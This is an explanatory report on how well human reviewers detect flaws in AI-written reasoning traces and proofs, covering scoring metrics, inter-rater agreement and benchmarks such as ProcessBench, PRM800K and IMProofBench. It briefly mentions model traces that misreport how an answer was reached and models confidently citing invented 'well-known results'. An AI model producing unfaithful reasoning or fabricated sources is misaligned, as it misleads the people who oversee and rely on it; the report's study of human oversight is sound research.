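# Can human reviewers reliably find flaws in AI reasoning? What the studies show

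## What reviewers are asked to do and how their work is scored

A reasoning trace is the series of written steps that a language model produces before or alongside an answer. For a question in algebra or law, the trace is usually several sentences or equations that lead, or seem to lead, to a conclusion. Writing out the steps helps models with multi-step problems and gives people a text to check. Research groups now pay people to check these traces, and some have measured how well these reviewers do.

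This report uses "reviewer" for the people the literature calls raters, annotators, labellers or judges. Reviewers look for flaws, meaning steps that are false, do not follow, or omit something the argument needs. Before they can start, someone has to decide what counts as a step. In their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that researchers often split a reasoning trace at every sentence or every blank line, which can produce steps of very uneven size.

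### Why people check traces

Much of the checking has been done to train other models. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a second model that scores each step of a new solution. In their comparisons, a scorer trained on step labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

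Other projects build test sets to find out whether models can spot errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set on harder mathematics, people spent more than 500 hours marking individual steps and reviewing the marks. *ToolComp* (2025) applies step labels outside mathematics, to models that call software tools in sequence.

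A person who wants to know whether to believe an answer has no official solution to compare it with. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspecting long processes, points out that the model's output is "fully readable", but checking whether each step is valid may take a human expert or a formal proof checker.

### Four tasks that look alike

Suppose a rectangular garden measures 3 metres by 6 metres, fencing costs £5 a metre, and the owner wants a fence round all four sides. What will it cost? A model writes:

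1. The garden needs 3 × 6 = 18 metres of fence.
2. At £5 a metre, 18 metres cost 18 × 5 = £90.
3. The fence costs £90.

The answer and both multiplications are correct, but step 1 calculates the garden's area by multiplying the sides. The length of the fence is the perimeter, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6. Both calculations give 18 for a 3-by-6 rectangle, but for a garden of 4 metres by 6, the same method would give 24 metres of fence when only 20 are needed.

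A reviewer who judges only the final answer will accept this solution, as will a computer program that compares £90 with the known result, but a reviewer who judges the whole argument should reject it. A harder task, called localisation, is to find the first wrong step, which here is step 1. Explaining what is wrong with that step is harder still. Someone who objects that step 1 "should have added 3 and 6" has found the right step but given a bad reason, since 9 metres of fence would not go round the garden either.

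In the ProcessBench data, Zheng and colleagues found a flaw in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems, the most difficult of their four collections. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They do show that checking only the final answer can miss many errors in reasoning.

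In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind measured how many solutions had wrong final answers and, separately, how many of the solutions with *correct* answers contained at least one wrong step. They separated the two because a teacher who has the answers can easily throw out solutions with wrong final answers, but bad steps that lead to a correct answer are much harder to filter out.

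Most localisation studies ask reviewers for only the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues chose this rule because steps after an error can be hard to label. In the 4-by-6 garden example, step 2 would read 24 × 5 = £120. The multiplication is correct but the result is useless, so reviewers could disagree about how to label the step. Lightman and colleagues used the same rule, partly to keep the work manageable, since reviewers without an answer to compare against already have to find the first mistake to decide that a solution is wrong. Because these studies stop at the first error, their data don't show whether reviewers would notice a second, unrelated flaw later in the solution.

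Few projects ask reviewers to explain their verdicts. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), experts recorded a yes-or-no verdict, the category of error and a written explanation. The team also had language models review the same material, and their explanations showed that the weaker, openly available models often gave wrong reasoning for a correct verdict. People can presumably also reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning, and a study that records only verdicts would count that as a success. In ToolComp, reviewers have to go further and rewrite each step they reject, so that the model can continue from the corrected version.

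Studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. Zheng and colleagues include mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, as well as missing conditions or justifications. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. ToolComp's reviewers judge whether a step is a reasonable action towards the answer, which is a looser test than whether it is correct. Omissions are particularly hard to judge. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a trivial statement, roughly that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

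Reviewers also work from different materials. Uesato and colleagues showed theirs a reference solution, which is a known correct solution to compare with. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. Checking a proof with a reference solution is a different task from checking it without one, so hit rates from the two don't measure the same thing.

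### Scoring a reviewer against an answer key

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 solutions, 20 of which contain a flaw. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20 flawed solutions and also flags 8 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Flawed (20) | Sound (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewer accepts it | 8 | 72 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items, 20 of them flawed, and flags 12 of the flawed items and 8 of the sound ones. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Raw accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The reviewer correctly flagged 12 items and correctly passed 72, so raw accuracy is 84 out of 100, or 84%.

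A reviewer who flags nothing would score 80%, only four points below that 84%, because 80 of the 100 solutions are sound. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound solutions accepted. The first reviewer gets (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 60% | 10% | 84% | 75% |
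| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 20% | 50% |

Raw accuracy depends heavily on the share of items that are flawed, which the researchers choose. The last row is there because a hit rate alone is just as easy to inflate. If a paper reports that its reviewers caught 90% of errors but not how much sound work they also rejected, readers can't tell how well the reviewers distinguished flawed work from sound work.

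Many machine-learning papers call the hit rate "recall" and also report "precision", the share of flags that are correct (here 12 out of 20, or 60% again). The "F1 score" can refer to two different calculations. Kamoi and colleagues use the usual one, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (a kind of average that sits closer to the lower of the two numbers). Zheng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed items and accuracy on sound ones. The reviewer in the example scores 60% by Kamoi's calculation and 72% by Zheng's, ignoring whether the reviewer located each flaw correctly.

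A single summary score can also hide which kinds of mistakes reviewers make. In one test by Kamoi and colleagues, experts checked mathematics word problems that GPT-4 had written and got an F1 score of 90%. Their precision was 100% and their recall was 81.8%, which means they raised no false alarms but missed nearly a fifth of the flawed responses. The test had only 35 items.

Localisation, or marking the step where the error occurs, should be counted separately. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 flawed solutions and flags the right step in 9 of those 12. A study can report this as 9 out of 12 (75% of catches) or 9 out of 20 (45% of all flawed solutions). Both are legitimate, but the second is more useful because it measures how often the reviewer correctly marks the error in a flawed solution.

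### Scoring reviewers against each other

Often there is no agreed correct answer to check reviewers against, so researchers measure how often reviewers agree with each other instead. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 solutions and each flags 20, including 12 that both flag. Then each flags 8 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 72. They give the same verdict on 12 + 72 = 84 solutions, so raw agreement is 84%.

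Some of that would happen anyway. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who introduced kappa in 1960, was concerned, as McHugh recounts in a guide for medical researchers, that people who do not know the right answer will still agree some of the time. If both reviewers scattered their 20 flags at random, they would both flag an item 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both accept it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement on chance that the reviewers achieved:

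kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows how far raw agreement can mislead. If 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

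Variants of kappa exist for larger groups of reviewers and for incomplete data, and James (2026) explains them in detail in *Counting on Consensus*. James also discusses the verbal scales that many papers attach to kappa, on which 0.5 usually counts as "moderate". These thresholds are not universally accepted. Kappa also changes with how common flaws are in the material, a limitation that the medical primer *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) points out, so it seems wiser to look at the raw counts where a paper supplies them.

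### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss every flaw. If two reviewers dislike an unfamiliar but correct method, and both flag the same 20 sound solutions for using it while passing all 20 flawed ones, their kappa is 1 but their hit rate is zero. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event "may well share the same prejudice" and both be wrong. James adds that oversimplified instructions can raise agreement, and that low agreement sometimes reflects real ambiguity in the material rather than careless work.

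The two worked examples above use the same numbers. In the first, a reviewer's flags are compared with an answer key, the set of verdicts that a study treats as correct when it scores people. The reviewer flagged 20 items, the answer key lists 20 as flawed, and 12 items are on both lists. In the second, another reviewer's flags replace the answer key. Both calculations give 84%, which is accuracy in the first example and agreement in the second, because only the first treats one set of verdicts as correct.

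The answer keys used to score reviewers are also made by people. Lightman and colleagues had researchers mark the wrong steps in a set of test questions, and admitted only labellers who matched those marks at least 75% of the time on 30 questions. Kamoi and colleagues had a second expert verify each label. The Hard2Verify annotations went through three rounds of human review. In each case, the key depends on people doing the same task whose difficulty is in question, but with more time or more help.

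The measured error rate can depend heavily on how raters' judgments are combined. In the final evaluation by Uesato and colleagues, two raters read each solution. For one model, the share of correct-answer solutions with flawed reasoning was 7.9% if both raters had to flag an error and 31.7% if one was enough. The headline figure, 19.8%, is the average of the two. So the raters must have disagreed on 23.8% of these solutions and agreed on about 76%. If they flagged errors equally often, kappa is roughly 0.25. The problems were grade-school word problems, and the raters had reference solutions.

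Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by inserting an error into a sound trace, so that they know where it is. However, a planted error may not resemble the ones that models make naturally. In some fields machines can produce the answer key, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as recomputing arithmetic or running a proof checker. An arithmetic check alone would not have caught the error in the garden trace.

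### The argument and the computation behind it

All of these measures assess the argument as written, not whether it matches the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" to mean that the steps are sound and "faithfulness" to mean that the trace reflects the information the model relied on.

A trace can contain faulty reasoning and still report accurately how the model reached its answer, and the reverse is also possible. In the garden example, the model might really have multiplied 3 by 6 because it confused area with perimeter, in which case the trace accurately records a mistake. Or it might have met the problem in training, recalled £90, and produced some plausible steps to go with it. The text would be the same, and a reviewer would be right to flag step 1 in both cases. A sound trace can also accompany an answer the model reached another way, and experiments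 have found traces that misreport how the model got its answer.

Lee and Hockenmaier found that most authors call a trace "faithful" if it is consistent with the question and with its own earlier steps, which a reviewer can check by reading. Others use the word for a trace that accurately represents the model's internal process. Testing for that kind of faithfulness requires access to the model, which a reader does not have. Nwadike and colleagues describe changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does not, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

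## Doctoral-level annotators looking for the first wrong step

Large-scale labelling of reasoning steps began in 2023 with PRM800K, the data set that Lightman and colleagues collected to train their step-scoring model. Labellers had to score at least 75% on an entrance test of 30 questions, so the typical labeller may have done a good deal better. Most of the labelling took place in ten rounds. Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and dropped labellers whose agreement with the researchers' marks fell too low.

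The labellers could also see the right answer, so they usually knew that a solution contained an error and only had to find it. The team picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but still scored well with the latest version of the model, and only about 14% of the solutions in the data set end in a correct answer.

PRM800K was mainly training data, which can tolerate some wrong labels, but a test set needs labels that are almost always right. Zheng and colleagues therefore had at least three experts annotate each solution in ProcessBench, the test set they built in December 2024, and they published how often the experts agreed.

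The problems came from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and a language model then re-split them into steps of more even size. The team kept equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from the other three.

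The reviewers had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial first. For each solution, they gave the number of the first wrong step or reported that there was none. One test case asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. In the first step of its solution, the model states that cosine repeats every 360°, and in the second it subtracts 360° to get 208°. The third step, which is labeled as the first wrong one, uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This rule is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and it leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

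### How often the experts agreed

Each solution went to three reviewers. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, stopping once three verdicts matched. Verdicts that a solution was flawed matched only if they identified the same first wrong step. If no three of the five verdicts matched, the team discarded the solution.

The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three reviewers agreed immediately.

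| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls in both columns as the problems get harder, and a larger share of solutions needed all five reviewers. Among flawed solutions, that share was 12.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on Omni-MATH. Across flawed and sound solutions together, the first three reviewers agreed on about 81% of the GSM8K set and 56% of the Omni-MATH set. Part of that drop is due to the higher proportion of flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH set, 76% compared with 52% for GSM8K.

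The verdict that three reviewers shared became the final label, so there was no separate answer key and none of these percentages is a hit rate. They still allow a rough estimate of how often a single reviewer's verdict matched the final label. All three verdicts matched when the first three reviewers agreed, three of four matched when the team needed a fourth reviewer, and three of five matched when it needed a fifth.

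| | Verdicts matching the label, flawed solutions | Verdicts matching the label, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 98% |
| Omni-MATH | 79% | 92% |

On this estimate, a reviewer picked the accepted first wrong step in about four out of five flawed olympiad solutions, and reported an error in about one in twelve sound ones. The true figures are probably worse, because each reviewer's verdict helped decide the label it is compared with, and because the estimate leaves out the disputed solutions.

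### Why flawed solutions produce more disagreement

Reviewers agreed at once more often on sound olympiad solutions (80.1%) than on flawed grade-school ones (66.7%). The difficulty of the mathematics alone can't explain this, but the choice of answers probably helps explain it. Reviewers who all think a nine-step solution is flawed can still disagree about which of the nine steps is the first wrong one, while those who find no error have only one answer to give.

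Suppose three reviewers all see that a solution is wrong. The model makes an unjustified assumption in step 4 and uses it to derive something false in step 5, and each reviewer is equally likely to mark either step. All three will choose the same step only a quarter of the time. If they had been asked only whether the solution contained a flaw, they would have agreed every time. So some of the gap between the two columns comes from the task itself, and would remain even with perfect reviewers if it were unclear enough where the solutions first went wrong.

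The published figures do not separate disagreement over whether there is a flaw from disagreement over where it is. For most of the flawed solutions, though, reviewers could easily tell that there was a flaw, because they had the correct final answers and 500 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, and 200 of the 207 on GSM8K, ended in a wrong one. The left-hand column of the first table therefore mostly reflects whether reviewers agreed on where the flaw was. In a third of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, three people with doctoral-level mathematics could not all agree on the first wrong step.

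Solution length could also explain some of the decline down that column. Flawed GSM8K solutions averaged 5.3 steps and flawed Omni-MATH solutions averaged 8.6, so annotators had more steps to choose from on Omni-MATH. The effect is probably modest, because many of the errors came early, within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH.

The sound solutions are better evidence that difficulty itself matters. When reviewers did not agree at once on a sound solution, at least one of the three had flagged a step that the eventual majority accepted. This happened on about 4% of sound GSM8K solutions and 20% of sound Omni-MATH ones. The sound Omni-MATH solutions were also longer, at 7.4 steps compared with 5.1 for GSM8K, which gave reviewers more chances to object, but two extra steps seem unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

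### Reference solutions and discarded disputes

Two of the team's choices make these figures look better than they would for unaided reviewers. First, the team gave reviewers the reference solutions and answers, with instructions to keep checking the model's solution step by step. Zheng and colleagues did this because they found that olympiad problems could be difficult even for doctoral students in mathematics. The reviewers did not have to solve the problems, but they told the team that they hesitated when they were unsure how a correct solution would go, which made their work slower and less accurate.

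This is a sensible way to get better labels, but it means the agreement figures describe people who could see the expected conclusion and one way of reaching it. How much the references helped is unknown, because there are no matching figures from reviewers who worked without them. The hesitation does suggest that checking an argument and solving the problem are less separate than they sound. A reviewer who doesn't know how to solve the problem may be able to verify each line of algebra and still not know whether the plan makes sense.

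References could also do harm, which is why Lightman and colleagues withheld theirs. A reviewer who has just read an official proof by induction may be too suspicious of a correct proof that uses another method. If all the reviewers of a solution read the same official proof, they might agree more often but produce a less accurate label.

The second choice was to discard about 30% of the solutions, either because they never got three matching verdicts out of five or for a rarer reason described below. The percentages in the first table cover only the remaining solutions.

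The overall discard rate is not broken down by difficulty, so any correction needs an assumption. If the discards were spread evenly, the team would have discarded 30 of every 100 solutions of the kind in the bottom left cell of the first table and kept 70. Annotators would have agreed immediately on 47.8% of those 70, which is about 33% of the original 100. Under the same assumption, the rate falls from 80.1% to about 56% for sound Omni-MATH solutions and from 66.7% to about 47% for flawed GSM8K solutions.

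Assuming an even spread probably understates the disagreement on hard problems. Suppose each reviewer independently had a three-in-four chance of giving the majority verdict on any flawed Omni-MATH solution, and the remaining verdicts were scattered. Immediate agreement among the kept solutions would then be about 47%, very close to what the team found. But only about 10% of these solutions would fail to get three matching verdicts. The discard rate for the whole project was three times that, even though flawed Omni-MATH solutions drew the most disagreement. The most likely explanation is that disagreement was concentrated in particular solutions, which were then discarded.

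Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that the discarded solutions may involve especially challenging problems, which could bias the test set, and that such cases may have been beyond their reviewers. They also warn that some of the surviving labels may be wrong, particularly at olympiad level. For a benchmark meant to score language models, discarding disputes is easy to defend, because a label that experts cannot agree on is not much use for scoring anything. It is a bigger problem for anyone using the same data to judge how well people find flaws, since it removes the cases that people found hardest. (The share of flawed items and the source of the errors can distort a study's results too.)

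More rarely, in fewer than 1% of cases, the team removed a solution from the finished set because the reviewers agreed it had no error although its final answer differed from the reference answer. Most of these were olympiad problems. Either the experts missed a flaw when they should have known from the reference answer that there was one, or the reference answer was itself wrong.

### What checking only the answer would miss

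The reviewers also found faulty reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer, in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions.

The Omni-MATH figure includes solutions with missing justifications, so a solution that spots a pattern, assumes it continues and gets the right number would count as flawed. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of the correct answers were lucky accidents. A missing justification is a problem for someone who needs a proof, but not for someone who only needs the number.

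A checker that checked only whether the final answer was correct would catch 200 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions (97%) and 500 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions (66%). It would raise no false alarms, but only because the team had removed every solution with a wrong answer and no agreed flaw.

These hit rates also depend on the decision to make half of the final answers wrong. Suppose a better model gets 90 of 100 olympiad answers right, but 51.8% of those correct answers still rest on a flawed argument. That makes about 47 flawed solutions with correct answers and 10 with wrong ones, so checking the answers would catch 10 of about 57, or 18%. This is not a forecast, because a better model would presumably also make fewer of these hidden errors. But as wrong answers become rarer, a larger share of the remaining flaws will be in solutions that an answer check accepts, and finding them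 will require reading the steps.

### Longer traces and newer models

The ProcessBench solutions came from 2024 models and were short, averaging five to nine steps. Later projects have dealt with much longer ones. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 traces from three early models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens (words and word fragments), or very roughly 3,000 words, and the longest had more than 13,000 tokens.

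The team thought that checking such traces one step at a time would be "exceedingly challenging" for people, so they had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task. Traces had an average of 16 sections. Reviewers with master's degrees or doctorates then marked errors throughout each trace and recorded whether each section was useful and whether the model was reconsidering its earlier work. They judged 27% of the sections to be redundant and about two thirds of the reconsidering to be unproductive.

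Finding the first wrong step is less useful in traces like these, because a model may make a mistake, notice it, go back and finish correctly. A reviewer who stops at the first error would reject an argument that ends up sound. That is one reason to mark the whole trace, although it means much more reading. He and colleagues put the cost at about $15 per trace. They assigned three people to mark each trace and two to check the marks, while another five made spot checks across the set. They gave some batches to more than one group of reviewers so that they could measure consistency and order revisions where it was too low. Like the 75% pass mark for PRM800K, this sets a standard for the labels but doesn't show how often reviewers agreed before the labels were corrected.

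*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some of them with diagrams. The traces averaged 20.8 steps, and the longest had 470. Six reviewers with at least undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject marked every step for correctness, type of error and cause. The team gave them reference solutions so that they could understand the correct approach before looking at the model's. The set has more than 50,000 step labels, so each reviewer must have marked thousands of steps, even though some of the labels belong to official solutions, whose steps automatically count as correct. To measure agreement, the team had a random subset marked more than once. Solutions with large discrepancies went back for another round, and the reviewers met regularly to settle difficult cases. This probably improved the final labels, but it also removed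 much of the original disagreement from them.

The number of steps in a trace doesn't reliably show how much work it takes to check. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* came from three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and averaged only about nine steps, similar to the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. But they were attempts at recent olympiad problems, most of which had no short final answer to check. The first reviewer spent an average of 90 minutes on each proof, and later rounds of review took another 63. The longest took up to four hours. The 52 reviewers, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, could use the official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models.

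Those 90 minutes work out to nearly ten minutes per step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, report about ten minutes per trace of science or logic reasoning. Those traces averaged 13.7 steps, so each step took about 45 seconds. The comparison is loose because the material and the reviewers were different, but the gap is more than tenfold. Anyone who wants people to check AI proofs should probably plan reviewing time by the difficulty of the argument and largely ignore its length.

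The instructions for *Hard2Verify* also deal with two of the ambiguities that lead reviewers to choose different steps. If a proof leaves out a case, no step contains the mistake, so reviewers mark the conclusion as wrong. A step that relies on an earlier wrong step also counts as wrong, even if its own logic is fine. Both rules are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a reviewer could reasonably say that when a case is missing, the error is where the proof lists its cases. But shared rules keep reviewers who found the same flaw from appearing to disagree. Without them, researchers may blame reviewers for disagreements caused by a gap in the instructions.

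Sun and colleagues give the most detailed agreement figures since ProcessBench. Their 3,595 traces came from 15 models and cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three reviewers with bachelor's degrees looked for the first wrong step. When they disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons and could either change their mind or argue back, for up to two rounds. The table gives the share of traces on which all three agreed *after* this discussion, for four of the nine subjects. (Abductive reasoning means finding the cause that explains an observation.)

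| Subject | Flawed traces | Sound traces |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Chemistry | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Abductive reasoning | 71.0% | 91.1% |
| Mixed logical reasoning | 63.5% | 80.5% |

The gap in agreement between flawed and sound traces persists in subjects other than mathematics, even after reviewers have had a chance to persuade one another. On more than a third of the flawed traces in mixed logical reasoning, one of the three reviewers still disagreed at the end. With flawed and sound traces combined, full agreement ranged from 72.0% to 92.1% across the nine subjects. The paper's overall figure of 76.4% is inconsistent with these figures, since the subjects are almost equal in size and average about 81%.

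The higher numbers are not evidence that logic and science are easier to check than olympiad mathematics, because they count agreement after an argument, while the ProcessBench percentages count agreement at the first attempt. The discard rate was also lower, at about 15%, but two matching verdicts out of three were enough to keep a trace, whereas Zheng and colleagues required three. Reviewers could also skip a trace if they felt they did not know enough about the subject, which would tend to remove some of the weaker verdicts from the count.

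The highest agreement comes from *GRACE* (2026), a test set for reasoning about a supplied text, where reviewers have the narrower task of deciding whether each step is faithful to that text. Pairs of reviewers labelled the steps independently and reached a kappa of 0.82, or 0.75 when they also had to name the type of error. A fifth person settled the disagreements. A kappa for single steps can't be compared directly with three-way agreement on whole solutions, but it makes sense that this task is easier, because reviewers can check each step against the source text and judge it separately, without having to choose one step out of nine.

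Two kinds of selection affect that result in opposite directions. The team built the test set from traces on which AI judges had disagreed, which should make it harder for people too, if people and models find the same steps difficult. But each pair of reviewers first decided whether a trace was suitable for the task, and this may have removed some of the most confusing ones.

AI models now also help decide how people check the rest. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two models from different companies first label every step, and whether they agree determines which kind of human review a trace gets. The team chose unrelated models to reduce the risk that both would make the same systematic mistake. Both can still miss the same flaw, which human reviewers will then see, if at all, among the traces on which the models agreed.

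## Mathematicians grading AI-written proofs

Most of the solutions in the step-labelling projects ended in an answer that reviewers could compare with the official one. A proof problem usually states its conclusion in the question, so even a worthless attempt can end with the right statement. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One model writes n² + n as n(n + 1) and notes that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. Another calculates 2, 6, 12 and 20 for n = 1 to 4 and says the pattern continues. All four numbers are correct, but a grader should reject this attempt because four cases don't prove the claim for every whole number.

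A third model writes only "n² + n = n(n + 1), which is even". Most mathematicians would accept that, but someone marking a school exam might deduct a point for the missing reason. No step is wrong, so the grader has to decide how much the proof may leave out, which depends on who it is for. A fourth model treats odd and even n separately, without factorising. Its proof is also valid, so a grader has to accept it even if their reference solution is the first proof.

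AI-written proofs often take unfamiliar routes. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times each. About 27% of the proofs were valid but took a different route from the proof in the standard English translation. The share rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest published proofs to 69% for those with the longest. An AI judge did most of the sorting, and two human experts checked a sample of the different-route proofs. If the pattern holds elsewhere, graders will see unfamiliar arguments most often on the problems that are already hardest to check.

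### How much a gap should cost

Graders can handle gaps by giving partial credit. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used the 0-to-7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for 435 model-written proofs of competition problems. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives two points for a key counting step, caps the score at 6 if the proof moves to a simpler case without justifying that step, and deducts a point for minor gaps.

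Five experts with a background in mathematics competitions then marked the proofs. The team told them to use the scheme as a guide and to credit other valid methods. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled the remaining differences by discussion.

For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, to mark more than 1,300 university-level proofs by five models. Their scale has six values between 0 and 1. A score of 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure, 0.9 means an oversight in presentation, and 0.9 or above is a pass. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The instructions were to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever method it used. The marking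 took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

As with the step labels that reviewers settled by discussion, the final scores don't show how often the first two graders agreed.

### Agreeing on the result, disagreeing on the logic

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 77 research-level problems, provides better evidence on that point. Mathematicians wrote problems in their own fields and then graded the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Graders give 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. They also answer eight yes-or-no questions about what the model got right and wrong.

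To test the grading, several people independently marked the answers to 18 of the questions, which produced 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. The two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.40. This implies that chance would have produced exact agreement about 27% of the time.

The 89.6% rate of agreement within one point is weaker evidence of consistent grading than it seems, because two people picking scores at random on a four-point scale would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. One point can also be the difference between a complete proof and an incomplete one.

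Agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied a great deal:

| Question for the grader | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did the model understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Is the progress useful? | 75.9% |
| Did it invent facts or sources? | 74.4% |
| Is there a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Is there a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
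| Is the logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

These figures leave out every comparison in which either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", so they probably flatter the graders.

In a third of the remaining comparisons, one grader found faulty logic and the other did not. How far their agreement exceeds chance depends on how often graders reported faulty logic. If both reported it in 40% of answers, close to the rate for the weakest model on this measure in the main evaluation, they would agree 52% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 66.7% would then correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.3.

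Some of the disagreement must be about what to call an error. Two graders can notice the same false step, and one can call it a conceptual error while the other calls it a logical one. The grading page has a space for graders to write down their own conventions, and its example is a note that errors with matrices count as calculation errors and errors of theory as logical errors. We therefore can't tell from the percentages how often a grader missed a flaw and how often they put it in a different category.

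The data suggest that mathematicians are poor at diagnosing flaws, but are weaker evidence that they are good at detecting them. A grader can often judge the end result by comparing it with the sample solution, but a correct result can rest on a bad proof. The decision between a 3 and a lower score is the closest thing here to flaw detection, and the 56.2% figure doesn't separate it from other scoring decisions. Since diagnosis looks unreliable, anyone who wants to use a reviewer's comments to repair a proof or train a model should probably get a second reviewer.

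Schmitt and colleagues found that second graders sometimes failed an answer because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The team expects this to happen less often with the usual graders, who wrote the questions and know the field better. That seems right, but the second graders had good reason to be suspicious, because the team also found that models tend to make a single mistake and present it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". A reviewer who doesn't know a theorem has to look it up, since the citation reads the same whether the theorem is obscure or invented.

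Asking a second model is not a reliable way to check a proof. Schmitt and colleagues saw different models independently arrive at the same false shortcut, which could make a mistake look like a consensus.

### Marking proofs right or wrong

Agreement was much higher in a project that offered judges only two verdicts. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these collections, had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and give a short reason. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. The judges had all taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they had official solutions where these existed. They could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

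Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Across the whole collection, 43% of the proofs were correct. If the same share of the double-marked proofs was correct, the judges would have agreed on 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.80, twice the figure for IMProofBench.

The difference is too large to ignore, but it isn't a clean measure of how much harder research mathematics is to grade. The judges chose between two verdicts instead of four scores, they had instructions that the team had refined in a pilot of about 300 proofs, and they could decline the proofs they found hardest. (Agreement on step labels also fell as problems became harder.)

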